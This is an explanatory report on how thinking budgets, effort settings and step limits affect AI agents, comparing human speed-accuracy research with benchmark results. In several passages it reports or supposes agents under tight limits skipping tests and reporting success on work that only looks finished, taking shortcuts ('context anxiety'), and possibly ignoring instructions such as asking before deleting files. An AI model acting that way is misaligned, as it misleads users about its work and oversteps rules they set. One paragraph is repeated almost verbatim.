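# Thinking budgets, step limits and errors in AI agents

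## How an agent's thinking, context and steps are limited

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text to complete a task. It might search the web, open files, run commands or edit code, and it continues until it finishes or something stops it. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps the history and enforces the operator's limits.

Every agent's model can take only so much text into account at once. Operators often also cap how much text it may generate and how many actions the agent may take, because generating text costs money and takes time. It is less clear whether tighter limits only reduce how much an agent gets done, or also lead it to make more errors in the work it does and skip the checks that would have caught them.

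Most of these limits are measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Thinking tokens are those a model generates before it answers or acts. Users usually see either a summary of them or nothing.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, follows a small job in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The model requests a run of the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then reads the source file and the test file. It edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that message requests no tool. A turn is one pass through this loop. This job took four turns, while a large one can involve dozens of tool calls.

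Only one of the five tool calls in that run changes code. The other four find out what is wrong or whether the repair worked. These are verification steps, meaning steps intended to check whether earlier work is right. Much of the argument about limits is about these steps, because an agent could skip them and still hand in something that looks finished.

The model uses output tokens for its thinking, tool calls and text to the user. It generates these tokens one after another, so they account for much of the waiting. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the input to each request must include the conversation so far, along with the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and everything the tools have returned. If the agent opens a long file on turn 2, that file still takes up room in the context on turn 40.

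### Limits on tokens and on thinking

The bluntest control is a hard limit on output, which developers set for each request and which covers both thinking and visible text. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that when a Claude model reaches the limit, generation stops and the response includes a code giving the reason. OpenAI's models stop in the same way, sometimes before producing any visible text, and the customer still pays for the thinking. For that reason, OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for thinking and output. The limit applies separately to each request in an agent's loop, so it does not limit the whole run.

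A model can pace itself against a particular limit only if some software writes that limit into the text in front of it, because it has only that text and its training to go on. Google's *Gemini thinking* states that Gemini's output cap does not give the model this information. The infrastructure enforces the cutoff without changing how the model allocates its thinking. A Gemini model with a cap of 5,000 tokens should therefore behave over those 5,000 tokens just as it would with no cap. Researchers who study hard limits often also force the model to answer at the cap from whatever it has written so far.

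Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for all the work an agent does in response to one user message, with a running countdown shown to the model. In the documentation's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to audit some code for security problems. The countdown stands at about 95,000 after the agent's first thoughts and first tool call, about 88,200 after it has read the result and called a second tool, and about 81,000 after the final report. The budget is advisory, so a model may overrun it rather than stop in the middle of an action. The hard cap remains the only enforced limit on output. The countdown is meant to let the model finish its work in an orderly way, and the model thinks less as the number falls.

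An effort setting is a named level, such as low, medium or high. The developer chooses the level, and the model is trained to think less or more accordingly. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting has no fixed limit for the model to reach. At low effort, a model still thinks about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. Anthropic's system writes the chosen level into the prompt, so the model receives it.

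On Claude models, the effort setting affects how the model acts as well as how much it thinks. At lower levels, the model makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one call, and acts without first explaining a plan. Anyone comparing an agent at low and high effort therefore cannot attribute the whole difference to the amount of thinking.

Even at a given effort level, the amount of thinking varies from one request to the next. This is called adaptive thinking, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe a version of it. The model may answer a simple factual question without thinking, then think at length about a tricky bug in the same conversation. The effort level affects how readily the model thinks. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at max. OpenAI's models may generate a few hundred thinking tokens for one problem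 and tens of thousands for another. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* treats its levels as relative allowances that don't guarantee a particular number of tokens.

### How a model learns to follow an effort setting

The companies' documentation describes what each level does but not how the companies implement it, so this section describes the general method, which may differ from any one company's practice.

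Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. To teach effort levels, developers can write the level into the prompt and charge the model for length, at a price that depends on the level:

score = c − p × n

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens in the attempt, and p is the penalty per token, which is larger at low effort than at high effort. Suppose, in an invented example, that the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens at low effort and 0.01 at high effort, and that 3,000 extra tokens of rechecking would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90%. Rechecking would then add 0.1 to the expected score before the penalty. The penalty for the extra tokens is 0.3 at low effort, so training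 discourages rechecking there, but only 0.03 at high effort, so training encourages it.

A cap cuts off the end of a model's thinking, whatever is there, while training with a length penalty can remove any part that doesn't improve results on the training problems enough to offset the penalty. A second check of work that is usually right is an obvious candidate. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models drop their checks first, because the formula alone doesn't determine this. It depends largely on how often the check would have changed the answer.

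Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, expects models to keep receiving their effort mode through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company chooses effort levels from points on a curve relating computation to performance, to give users a useful range of options. Levels with the same name produce different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic tells developers to test again instead of carrying a setting over. Results at medium effort on one model therefore do not transfer directly to another.

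### Limits on the whole run

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the history, the tool results and its own new output. For most current Claude models it is a million tokens. If the input alone is too large, the system rejects the request with an error, and if the model fills the window while writing, generation stops. Long runs usually avoid both outcomes through compaction, in which the system replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. The summary may omit instructions from early in the run, so Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads again with every request.

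The context window also matters well before it is full. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, an effect informally called context rot. Long thinking uses up the same space the model needs for everything else.

Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive a running count of how many tokens they have left. After a tool call, the system might report that they have used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens. No other Claude model gets this count. Developers who want a newer model to work within an explicit token limit have to set a task budget or write the limit into the instructions.

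A step limit caps the number of turns an agent can take, which can stop it before it finishes a task. With a limit of two, the test-fixing agent described above would have run the tests, read both files and stopped before making its edit. When an agent built on Anthropic's software hits the limit, the developer's program gets an error code instead of a final answer. The completed work stays in the session, which the developer can resume with a higher limit. By default, there is no step limit.

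Spending limits work in much the same way. Anthropic's version also counts spending by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a job. Once spending reaches the limit, attempts to start another subagent fail, and the harness stops any still running in the background. Docker's *Budget* documents the software company's own agent tool, which also limits tokens and working time. A run that exceeds a limit ends with a message naming that limit.

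Anthropic's documentation does not specify whether the model gets any warning of a cap on turns or spending. An agent that has not been told it has five steps left cannot ration them or rush because so few remain. Two experiments with "a limit of ten steps" may therefore test different things if one states the limit in the prompt and the other only enforces it in the harness.

### The controls on current models

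Settings that control how much a model thinks spread with the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, and companies first designed them differently. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini accepted a thinking setting of low, medium or high. Claude models of the same period took a number of thinking tokens between 1,024 and 32,768, according to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to several providers' settings. Gemini 2.5 also took a number, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit. In November 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced a thinking level, which is set with a word instead of a number. Anthropic also switched to words, and several Claude models from Opus 4.6 onward reject a numerical thinking budget.

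By late 2026, named thinking levels are the norm. Claude Fable 5.2 has five (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) and defaults to high, with adaptive thinking always on. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same five but defaults to medium. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five names, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests to turn reasoning off. OpenAI adds a separate "pro" mode that does more work at any given level. Gemini 4 Argon has low, medium and high, and defaults to medium. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost*, reports an xhigh level on the Neon model, which Google launched in November. Among models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro always reasons and defaults to max, according to Tinfoil, a company that serves such models.

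App users, as well as developers, can now choose how much a model thinks. Anthropic's consumer app has an effort menu, and GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026) reports that the Gemini app gained low, medium and high thinking levels in October.

### Why operators turn the control down

An agent that needs forty steps and thinks for 500 tokens before each one generates 20,000 thinking tokens. At an assumed speed of 80 tokens a second, the thinking takes 250 seconds, or just over four minutes. At 4,000 thinking tokens a step, the total rises to 160,000 tokens and 2,000 seconds, or more than half an hour. Neither time includes running the tools.

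In the slower case, the user waits 50 seconds at every step before anything happens. Voss reports a similar wait of about 56 seconds before the first token for Gemini 4 Neon at xhigh. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort for about a month in early 2026 because of very long waits.

More thinking also costs more. Companies charge for thinking at the output rate, and recent Claude models by default keep earlier thinking in the conversation, where it counts as input on each later request. Over forty steps, the resent thinking adds up to 3.12 million input tokens if the agent thinks for 4,000 tokens a step, compared with 390,000 at 500 tokens a step. Caching makes those tokens cheaper but not free. At 4,000 tokens a step, thinking also fills 16% of a million-token context window by the end of the run.

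So there are good reasons to cut thinking, as long as the work does not suffer too much. There are three views on how limits affect the work. The first is that an agent with little room left becomes hasty, changing how it works and checking less, much as people make more errors when they answer sooner. The second is that a limit only reduces computation, so the agent works as before but does not get as far. The third is that more thinking is often wasted or even harmful, so a tighter limit may do little harm and sometimes improve the result.

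## The view that limits make agents hasty, as deadlines do people

On this view, a tight limit changes how an agent works from the start, as well as making the run shorter. An agent fixing a bug under a generous limit would read the surrounding code, consider a few possible causes, make the change and run the tests. Under a tight limit, it would accept the first plausible cause, edit the file without reading the rest, and report success without running the tests that would have shown whether the fix worked.

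Some people who use coding agents every day say the agents rush when their thinking or context is limited. Stella Laurenzo, who leads an AI software team at the chip company AMD, complained in April 2026 that Claude Code chose the action that required the least effort when it thought less, citing logs of her team's sessions. In 2025, engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts when it estimated that it was running out of context, which became known as context anxiety.

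A model need not feel hurried for this view to hold. Models learn from human writing, much of it by people with deadlines, so a model with a small budget in its prompt may produce the kind of work that people produce when time is short. Training with a length penalty could have the same effect if it discourages double-checking. The comparison is with how people behave under deadlines, which psychologists have measured for decades.

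### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren argued that response time alone is a poor measure of how long a mental process takes, because a person can always answer sooner by accepting more errors. Wickelgren recommended making people answer at several different times, some early and some late, and plotting the whole curve of accuracy against time. At first, people do no better than chance. Their accuracy then climbs steeply, and eventually it levels off at a ceiling that extra time does not raise. Researchers often describe the curve with this formula:

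accuracy = λ × (1 − exp(−β(t − δ))), for t greater than δ

Here t is the time allowed, δ is the moment when accuracy first rises above chance, β is the speed of the climb and λ is the ceiling. Accuracy is measured from chance, which is set to zero. If, for example, δ is 0.3 seconds and β is 4 per second, a person who has to answer at 0.8 seconds has reached 86% of the ceiling, and another half-second adds only 12 percentage points. A deadline therefore lowers accuracy much less once the curve has flattened than while it is steep.

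In *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task*, researchers divided 400 people into eleven groups with different deadlines. The average deadline ranged from 200 to 2,500 milliseconds, and a control group had six seconds. Nobody told the participants to hurry or be careful. Among answers given in time, accuracy was higher when the deadline was longer.

The best-known explanation is that a person gathers evidence bit by bit and answers when it reaches a bound. Picture a running total that starts at zero. Evidence pushes it toward the right answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person answers correctly if the total reaches +a first and wrongly if it reaches −a first. In the simplest version of the model:

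error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the number inside the brackets grows. When v and s both equal 1, a person with a bound of 1 gets 11.9% of decisions wrong and takes 0.76 time units on average. Halving the bound cuts the average time to 0.23 units but raises the error rate to 26.9%. Doubling it to 2 lowers the error rate to 1.8%, with an average time of 1.93 units.

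The evidence is equally good in all three cases. Only the amount a person requires before answering differs, and people can adjust that amount. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) used experiments to separate the two influences. The difficulty of the material affected the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate affected how much evidence people required.

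A lower bound is the simplest form of haste, but it does not explain everything people do under pressure. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people make 5,000 visual judgments each, under five degrees of emphasis on speed. The difference in response time between wrong and right answers followed a U-shaped curve across the five conditions, which the diffusion model cannot produce if pressure for speed changes only the bound. In *Understanding the causes of adapting and failing to adapt to time pressure*, Palada, Neal and colleagues (2023) write that people can also adapt by trying harder, which lets them process information faster, or by shifting their bias toward one of the answers.

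A trade-off curve by itself is also weak evidence of hurry. In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that identifies handwritten digits from simulated nerve signals and answers once its uncertainty falls below a threshold. When they raised the threshold, the network answered sooner and made more errors, but it followed the same process at every setting. An agent that makes more errors on a smaller budget could likewise be running the same process for less time. The better human evidence for the hasty view comes from experiments that recorded both how people worked and how well they did.

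### How people change their method under a deadline

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked 16 students to choose among four gambles at a time. Each gamble paid a different amount, up to $9.99, for each of four possible outcomes. Boxes on the screen hid the probabilities of the outcomes in one row and the payoffs in four rows below. A box opened only while the student kept the cursor on it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Each student made 40 choices, half of them with a 15-second time limit. In pilot tests, students without a time limit took about 50 seconds per choice.

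Under time pressure, the students opened boxes an average of 16.7 times per choice, compared with 35.0 without it. They also spent less time on each box, 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67. They spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities and the most likely outcome. They moved slightly from studying one gamble at a time toward comparing all the gambles on a single outcome, although this shift just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

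With only 20 boxes on the screen, at least 15 of the 35 openings without the clock must have been repeats. Under the clock, the average student opened too few boxes to see all 20 even once. Some repeats were probably needed for the arithmetic, since few people can hold 20 numbers in mind. Still, they are the closest thing to checking in this experiment, and students had little time for them under the clock.

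Payne and colleagues then gave ten other students 25 seconds. These students also worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but showed little sign of changing their method. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their method only if that is still not enough. The suggestion is plausible, but it rests on comparing two small groups.

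The students also adapted to the time limit. In the first half of the 15-second experiment, they scored 0.63 without the limit and 0.33 with it, on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is always choosing the gamble with the highest expected payoff. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it.

A simulation in the report helps explain how a cruder method can perform so well. Payne and colleagues programmed ten rules for choosing among options and capped the number of elementary operations each could use, such as reading a value or comparing two. The most thorough rule weighs every attribute of every option and adds up the results, which takes 160 operations on average. A much simpler rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute. A third, elimination by aspects, removes every option that falls below a cutoff on the most important attribute,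 then does the same with the next attribute until one option remains. When a rule ran out of operations, its choice was based on the results so far.

In the table, 1 is the thorough rule's score with no cap and 0 is the score for choosing at random. Each figure is an average over four kinds of problem.

| Rule | 150 operations | 100 operations | 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and add everything | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
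| Best on the most important attribute | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The thorough rule is clearly the best of the three with 150 operations. With 50, it does much worse than the others, because it studies some options in full and may never reach the rest, while the cruder rules look at least briefly at more of them. A person who knows time is short therefore does better to switch to a crude method than to start a thorough one and run out of time.

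The same reasoning applies to an agent, so haste can be a sensible response to a real limit. It does harm when the limit is looser than the agent believes, or when the agent skips a step that would have caught a serious mistake.

### Accepting what looks right

Hurried people also rely more on what they already believe. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. An example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because things other than flowers also need water.

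In 2005 Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes had people judge arguments like this one, either in the usual way or within 10 seconds. The time limit substantially increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct decisions. Evans and Curtis-Holmes had predicted this from the theory that a fast, belief-driven process competes with slower analysis, and that a deadline mainly restricts the analysis. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to accept a fix because it resembles fixes that usually work.

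Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how hard the argument is. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judged some arguments by logic and others by whether the conclusion was believable. On simple arguments, judging by logic took 9.7 seconds, only about 1.5 seconds longer than judging by belief. On complex ones, it took about 3.6 seconds longer. A deadline should therefore do most of its harm when the reasoning is hard. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde likewise found that believability affected accuracy on complex arguments but not on simple ones.

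### Time to find mistakes

Engineers who assess the safety of industrial plants try to quantify human error with methods such as HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. The assessor starts with a basic error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. A shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors can multiply the rate by up to 11. Only unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare has a larger maximum factor on Williams's list, at 17.

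The assessor also judges how fully each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. With that judgment written as p, the calculation for lack of time is:

adjusted error rate = basic error rate × ((11 − 1) × p + 1)

The basic error rate for returning a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking, is 3 in 1,000 attempts. The estimate rises to 18 in 1,000 if the shortage of time applies at half strength, and to 33 in 1,000 if it applies fully.

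This factor concerns the time to notice and fix a mistake, which is separate from the time to do the job. Someone might work at a normal pace and still have no time to check the result. Those who think limits make agents hasty claim something close to this. But the value of p is a matter of judgment, and Williams chose the multipliers for human operators, so the 11 can't be used to estimate how much an agent's error rate would rise.

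In a 2009 book, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described a more everyday version of the problem, which he calls the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. People at work rarely have time to be completely thorough, so they save effort by telling themselves that something looks fine, that it is normally all right, or that someone else will check it later. They are usually right, so they keep doing it. In Hollnagel's account, the shortcuts that lead to an accident are often the same ones that had worked before.

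Dropped checks could be just as hard to notice in an agent. Suppose an agent's first attempt is right 90% of the time, and running the tests lets it find and repair four-fifths of the failures, which raises its success rate to 98%. If it skips the tests, it fails five times as often, yet a user who tries it on ten tasks still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

### When people set their own pace

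In the deadline experiments, someone else set the time limit. The link between time and accuracy is much less clear when people choose their own pace. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, examined 29 data sets from cognitive tasks. Answers that took a person a little longer were not consistently more likely to be right, and response time was typically a weak predictor of accuracy.

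A quick answer is also not a reliable sign of carelessness. *Errors, Fast and Slow* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2024) drew on 31 experiments in which errors were sometimes faster than correct answers and sometimes slower. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, people with shorter deadlines were less accurate overall, but under any given deadline their slowest answers were the least accurate. The researchers attribute this to pressure that builds as time passes and outweighs the benefit of thinking for longer.

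Differences in difficulty can produce the same pattern. In the evidence model, a harder question has a lower drift. With the bound kept at 1, halving the drift raises the error rate from 11.9% to 26.9% and the average time from 0.76 to 0.92 units. If easy and hard questions were pooled, slow answers would be wrong more often, even though a higher bound would improve accuracy on both kinds.

Current models vary how much they think from one task to the next. If they think longest about the hardest tasks, long runs will often have worse results than short ones at the same setting, so comparing them cannot show what a tighter limit would do. To find out, researchers have to impose different limits on the same tasks.

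### Predictions for agents

If limits make agents hasty, an agent under a tighter limit should take fewer steps and spend a smaller share of them on checks, such as reading files, running tests and recomputing results. If that share stayed the same at every budget, it would be evidence against the view.

Errors should also become more common in the work that the agent does finish. People who know that time is short can change their method from the start, so an agent that knows its limit should make some of these errors early in the run.

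On this view, a limit should change how an agent works in advance only if the agent knows about it. As an announced limit approaches, a hasty agent might skip the remaining checks and submit something that looks finished. It should do the same if it wrongly believes that it is close to the limit. Shortcuts in that case would be especially good evidence for the view, because a shortage of computation could not explain them.

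Tighter limits should reduce accuracy most on hard tasks with a tempting wrong answer, as deadlines do when people judge arguments. If models also divide their effort as people do, they should think longest about the problems that take people longest.

Hurry can lead people to break rules as well as make mistakes. A person who is late may skip a required approval as readily as an optional check, because both take time. An agent under a tight limit might therefore break an explicit instruction that it understands, such as an order to ask before deleting files.

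## The view that a limit only takes away computation

One view is that a smaller budget only reduces the number of tokens an agent can generate, and therefore its computation. A language model generates each token from the preceding text, with roughly the same amount of computation each time. It has no clock or other measure of how long it has been running, so it can't change its answer because time is short, as a person with ten seconds left might. On this view, the agent makes more errors only because more of its work is unfinished when it stops.

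A hard limit that the model doesn't know about can only take away computation, at least until the limit takes effect. The stronger claim is that limits the model knows about work in much the same way. A budget in the prompt is one line among thousands, and training a model to follow an effort setting may mostly teach it when to stop.

The bolder claim is that limits work in much the same way even when the model knows about them. A budget in the prompt is one line among thousands, and training a model to follow an effort setting may mostly teach it when to stop.

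### Errors from unfinished work

A simple formula gives the accuracy that this view predicts:

accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × g

F is the share of tasks the agent finishes within its budget, a is its accuracy on those tasks, and g is its accuracy when it has to guess. In this invented example, the agent gets 90% of finished tasks and 20% of guesses right.

| Token budget | Tasks finished | Right after finishing | Right by guessing | Total accuracy |
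|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| 8,000 | 75% | 67.5% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 32,000 | 95% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

The agent gets 10% of its finished tasks wrong at every budget, but its overall error rate rises from 13.5% at the largest budget to 52% at the smallest, 2,000 tokens. Unfinished tasks account for 48 of those 52 percentage points.

If a and g stay the same, accuracy rises in step with the share of tasks finished. It climbs quickly while many tasks are being completed and levels off when few remain, much as it does in deadline experiments with people.

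In practice, a and g would both vary. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so accuracy on finished tasks should be slightly higher when the budget is small. A guess based on half-finished reasoning should also be better than one based on no reasoning. Neither effect requires the agent to change how it works.

### Accuracy under a token cap

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models did on four sets of competition mathematics problems under caps from about 32,000 tokens down to about 1,000. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right. The second column gives the average number of tokens the model used per problem under the loosest cap.

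| Model | Tokens used at 32K | 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K | 1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,472 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 42.8 | 7.6 |
| Hunyuan 3 | 9,552 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Step Flash | 10,147 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 25.8 |
| GLM Air | 11,278 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 49.6 | 28.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15,207 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 21.0 | 0.1 |

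The two wordiest models lost the most when the cap fell from 32K to 8K. Qwen 3.6 Plus dropped 41.5 points and GLM Air 36.5, compared with 17.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. On the hardest set, the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-Next scored 83.3% under the 32K cap, using an average of 16,183 tokens per problem. Under the 4K cap, every run used all 4,096 tokens, and the model got no problems right.

Average run length only partly explains how much accuracy a model loses under a tighter cap. Step Flash uses more tokens than Qwen3-Next but loses less, and it moves ahead at 8K. Its runs vary more in length. The two models use almost the same number of tokens on the easier MATH-500 problems, but on the AIME Step Flash averages 23,018 even with the 32K cap. Many of its longest runs had probably already failed under the loosest cap, so it had fewer correct answers to lose under tighter ones.

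The token averages also allow a rough check on whether models' finished answers get worse. Raising the cap from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens added 2,054 tokens to Qwen3-Next's average run. Only unfinished runs could use the extra allowance of 8,192 tokens, so about 25% of runs were still going and 75% had finished, averaged over that range. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 77.3%, with a midpoint of about 69%. If unfinished runs scored zero, about 92% of the finished ones were right.

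The same calculation gives 96% between 4K and 8K, and 91% between 16K and 32K. Finished answers were therefore no worse under tighter caps, and perhaps slightly better, as expected if easier problems finish first. These estimates are approximate because accuracy may not rise evenly within each range.

The curves fit the unfinished-work model well, but they are a poor test of whether a limit makes an AI hurry. Google does not tell Gemini its output cap, for example, so the cap could not have made it hurry. The results show how large a loss unfinished work can cause by itself.

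A tight cap can make a model score worse at a higher effort setting. Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at several settings, apparently with a cap of about 2,000 tokens. Its AIME score was 80.0% at low effort and 43.3% at max, while its average use rose from 1,074 to 1,556 tokens. It probably ran out of tokens more often at max. This evidence is weaker than the budget curves, because the AIME set has only 30 problems and some of the model's answers may have been misread. Misreading could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.1% on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing would score about 25% and GPT-5.5 scored 94.4% in the same evaluation.

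### Accuracy at different effort settings

Low effort does not cut a run off, so an effort curve measures something different from a cap curve.

One of the steepest published effort curves comes from FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The hardest 50 form the Diamond set. A patch scores zero if it has any flaw that would stop a maintainer from accepting it, such as not working correctly or going beyond the scope of the task. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets. Each model attempts every task five times at each effort setting.

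Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model scores 29.3% on Diamond at xhigh effort, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. A chart in the card shows Fable 5 passing about 11.5% of tasks at low effort and roughly 31% at max, while GPT-5.5 stays at about 5 or 6% throughout. The agents had no information about timeouts, so a deadline cannot explain Fable 5's lower scores at low effort.

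On the computation view, many Diamond tasks need more thinking than Fable 5 does at low effort but no more than it does at max. Few tasks fall in the equivalent range for GPT-5.5. Most of the tasks it fails are beyond it at any effort setting, so more tokens do not help.

Newer models have flatter curves on broader or easier sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its multi-benchmark index. The model generated 13.1 million tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at max, but its score rose only from 58 to 66. SitePoint reports that Claude Opus 5 scored about 48% at low effort, 53.4% at medium and about 53% at high on the 100-task main set of FrontierCode 1.1, although high effort costs twice as much as medium. Cognition has since replaced that version on its leaderboard with FrontierCode 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.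 A flat curve fits the computation view if the lower setting already lets the model complete nearly every task it can do.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with ten attempts at each problem at each of four effort settings. The model scored 98.3% at low effort, using about 42,000 tokens per attempt, and 99.8% at the three higher settings, where it used up to 100,000. Only one of the 240 proofs got less than full marks from more than one judge. In that attempt, made at low effort, the model proved only a special case and did not claim a complete solution. A hasty attempt would more likely have been a flawed proof presented as complete, but this is a single example.

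Coding agents' low-effort failures are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends higher effort when Claude goes wrong by skipping a file, not running the tests or abandoning a refactor (a reorganisation of existing code) partway through. The abandoned refactor is plainly unfinished, but the skipped file and missing test run could be either unfinished work or a hasty agent's shortcuts, and the final score is the same in both cases.

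### Stopping sooner or thinking better

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) examine whether a control such as an effort setting improves the answer a model gives after a fixed amount of thinking, or only makes the model stop sooner. Comparing final scores can't distinguish these effects, because the runs differ in length.

They ran each question with and without the control and compared the two runs at the same number of tokens. If a run had finished by then, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they closed the thinking section and took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability. They also recorded which runs had finished. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). The main models were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of gpt-oss, all open models from 2025 and much weaker than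 the current leading ones.

Interrupted thinking still improved accuracy. Qwen3-14B answered 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no thinking, 60.0% after 512 tokens of thinking, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. It answered 76.8% correctly when allowed to finish. Substituting thinking from a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the gain came from work on the question itself. A better version of the formula would therefore let g rise with the budget.

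They then asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it a token limit. The model thought 12 to 17% less, but the size of the limit made little difference. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median amount of thinking on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. At the same cutoff, the prompt changed accuracy by at most 2 points, with no consistent direction.

The model's internal activity suggests why. The researchers could identify the exact stated limit from that activity with more than 90% accuracy at the end of the prompt, but mostly did no better than chance soon after the thinking began. This is strong evidence that Qwen3-14B was not keeping track of how much of its limit remained. The finding may not apply to newer Claude models, which can receive a running countdown.

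The gpt-oss results support the computation view in another way. When both runs stopped at 512 tokens, low or medium effort beat high effort by 2.8 to 19.0 points, depending on the model and test. The researchers divided this lead according to which runs had finished:

| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Contribution to the lower setting's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still thinking | +3.4 to +15.8 |
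| Both still thinking | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 |

Most of the lead came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run was still thinking. Where neither had finished, no difference in accuracy was clearly distinguishable from zero. Where both had finished, there was little sign that lower effort made the answers worse, but questions that high effort finishes in 512 tokens are probably easy. High effort could still be more accurate if it had time to finish.

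One of the Qwen results is harder to reconcile with this view. An instruction to think concisely and produce a usable answer early raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5% at 512 tokens. Much of the effect came from finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0) among the pairs in which both runs were unfinished, so the instruction changed the thinking as well as its length. At 2,048 tokens, Carlon and colleagues found no clear difference among the unfinished pairs. The effect is small, and it improved the early answers, but it shows that words in the prompt can change how a model works from the start.

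The gpt-oss models were also less often confidently wrong when their thinking was interrupted. After completed low- or medium-effort thinking, they gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21 to 36% of their answers. When high-effort thinking was interrupted at the same length, they did so in 0.2 to 12%. An operator who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check could therefore miss some of the errors from completed runs.

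### How the answer is requested

After interrupting a run, researchers still have to get an answer from it, and the way they ask can change the result. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six open models a simple auction problem. The model saw what an item was worth to the bidder, together with five or seven possible bids and the estimated chance that each would win. It had to choose the bid with the highest expected profit:

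expected profit = chance of winning × (value of the item − bid)

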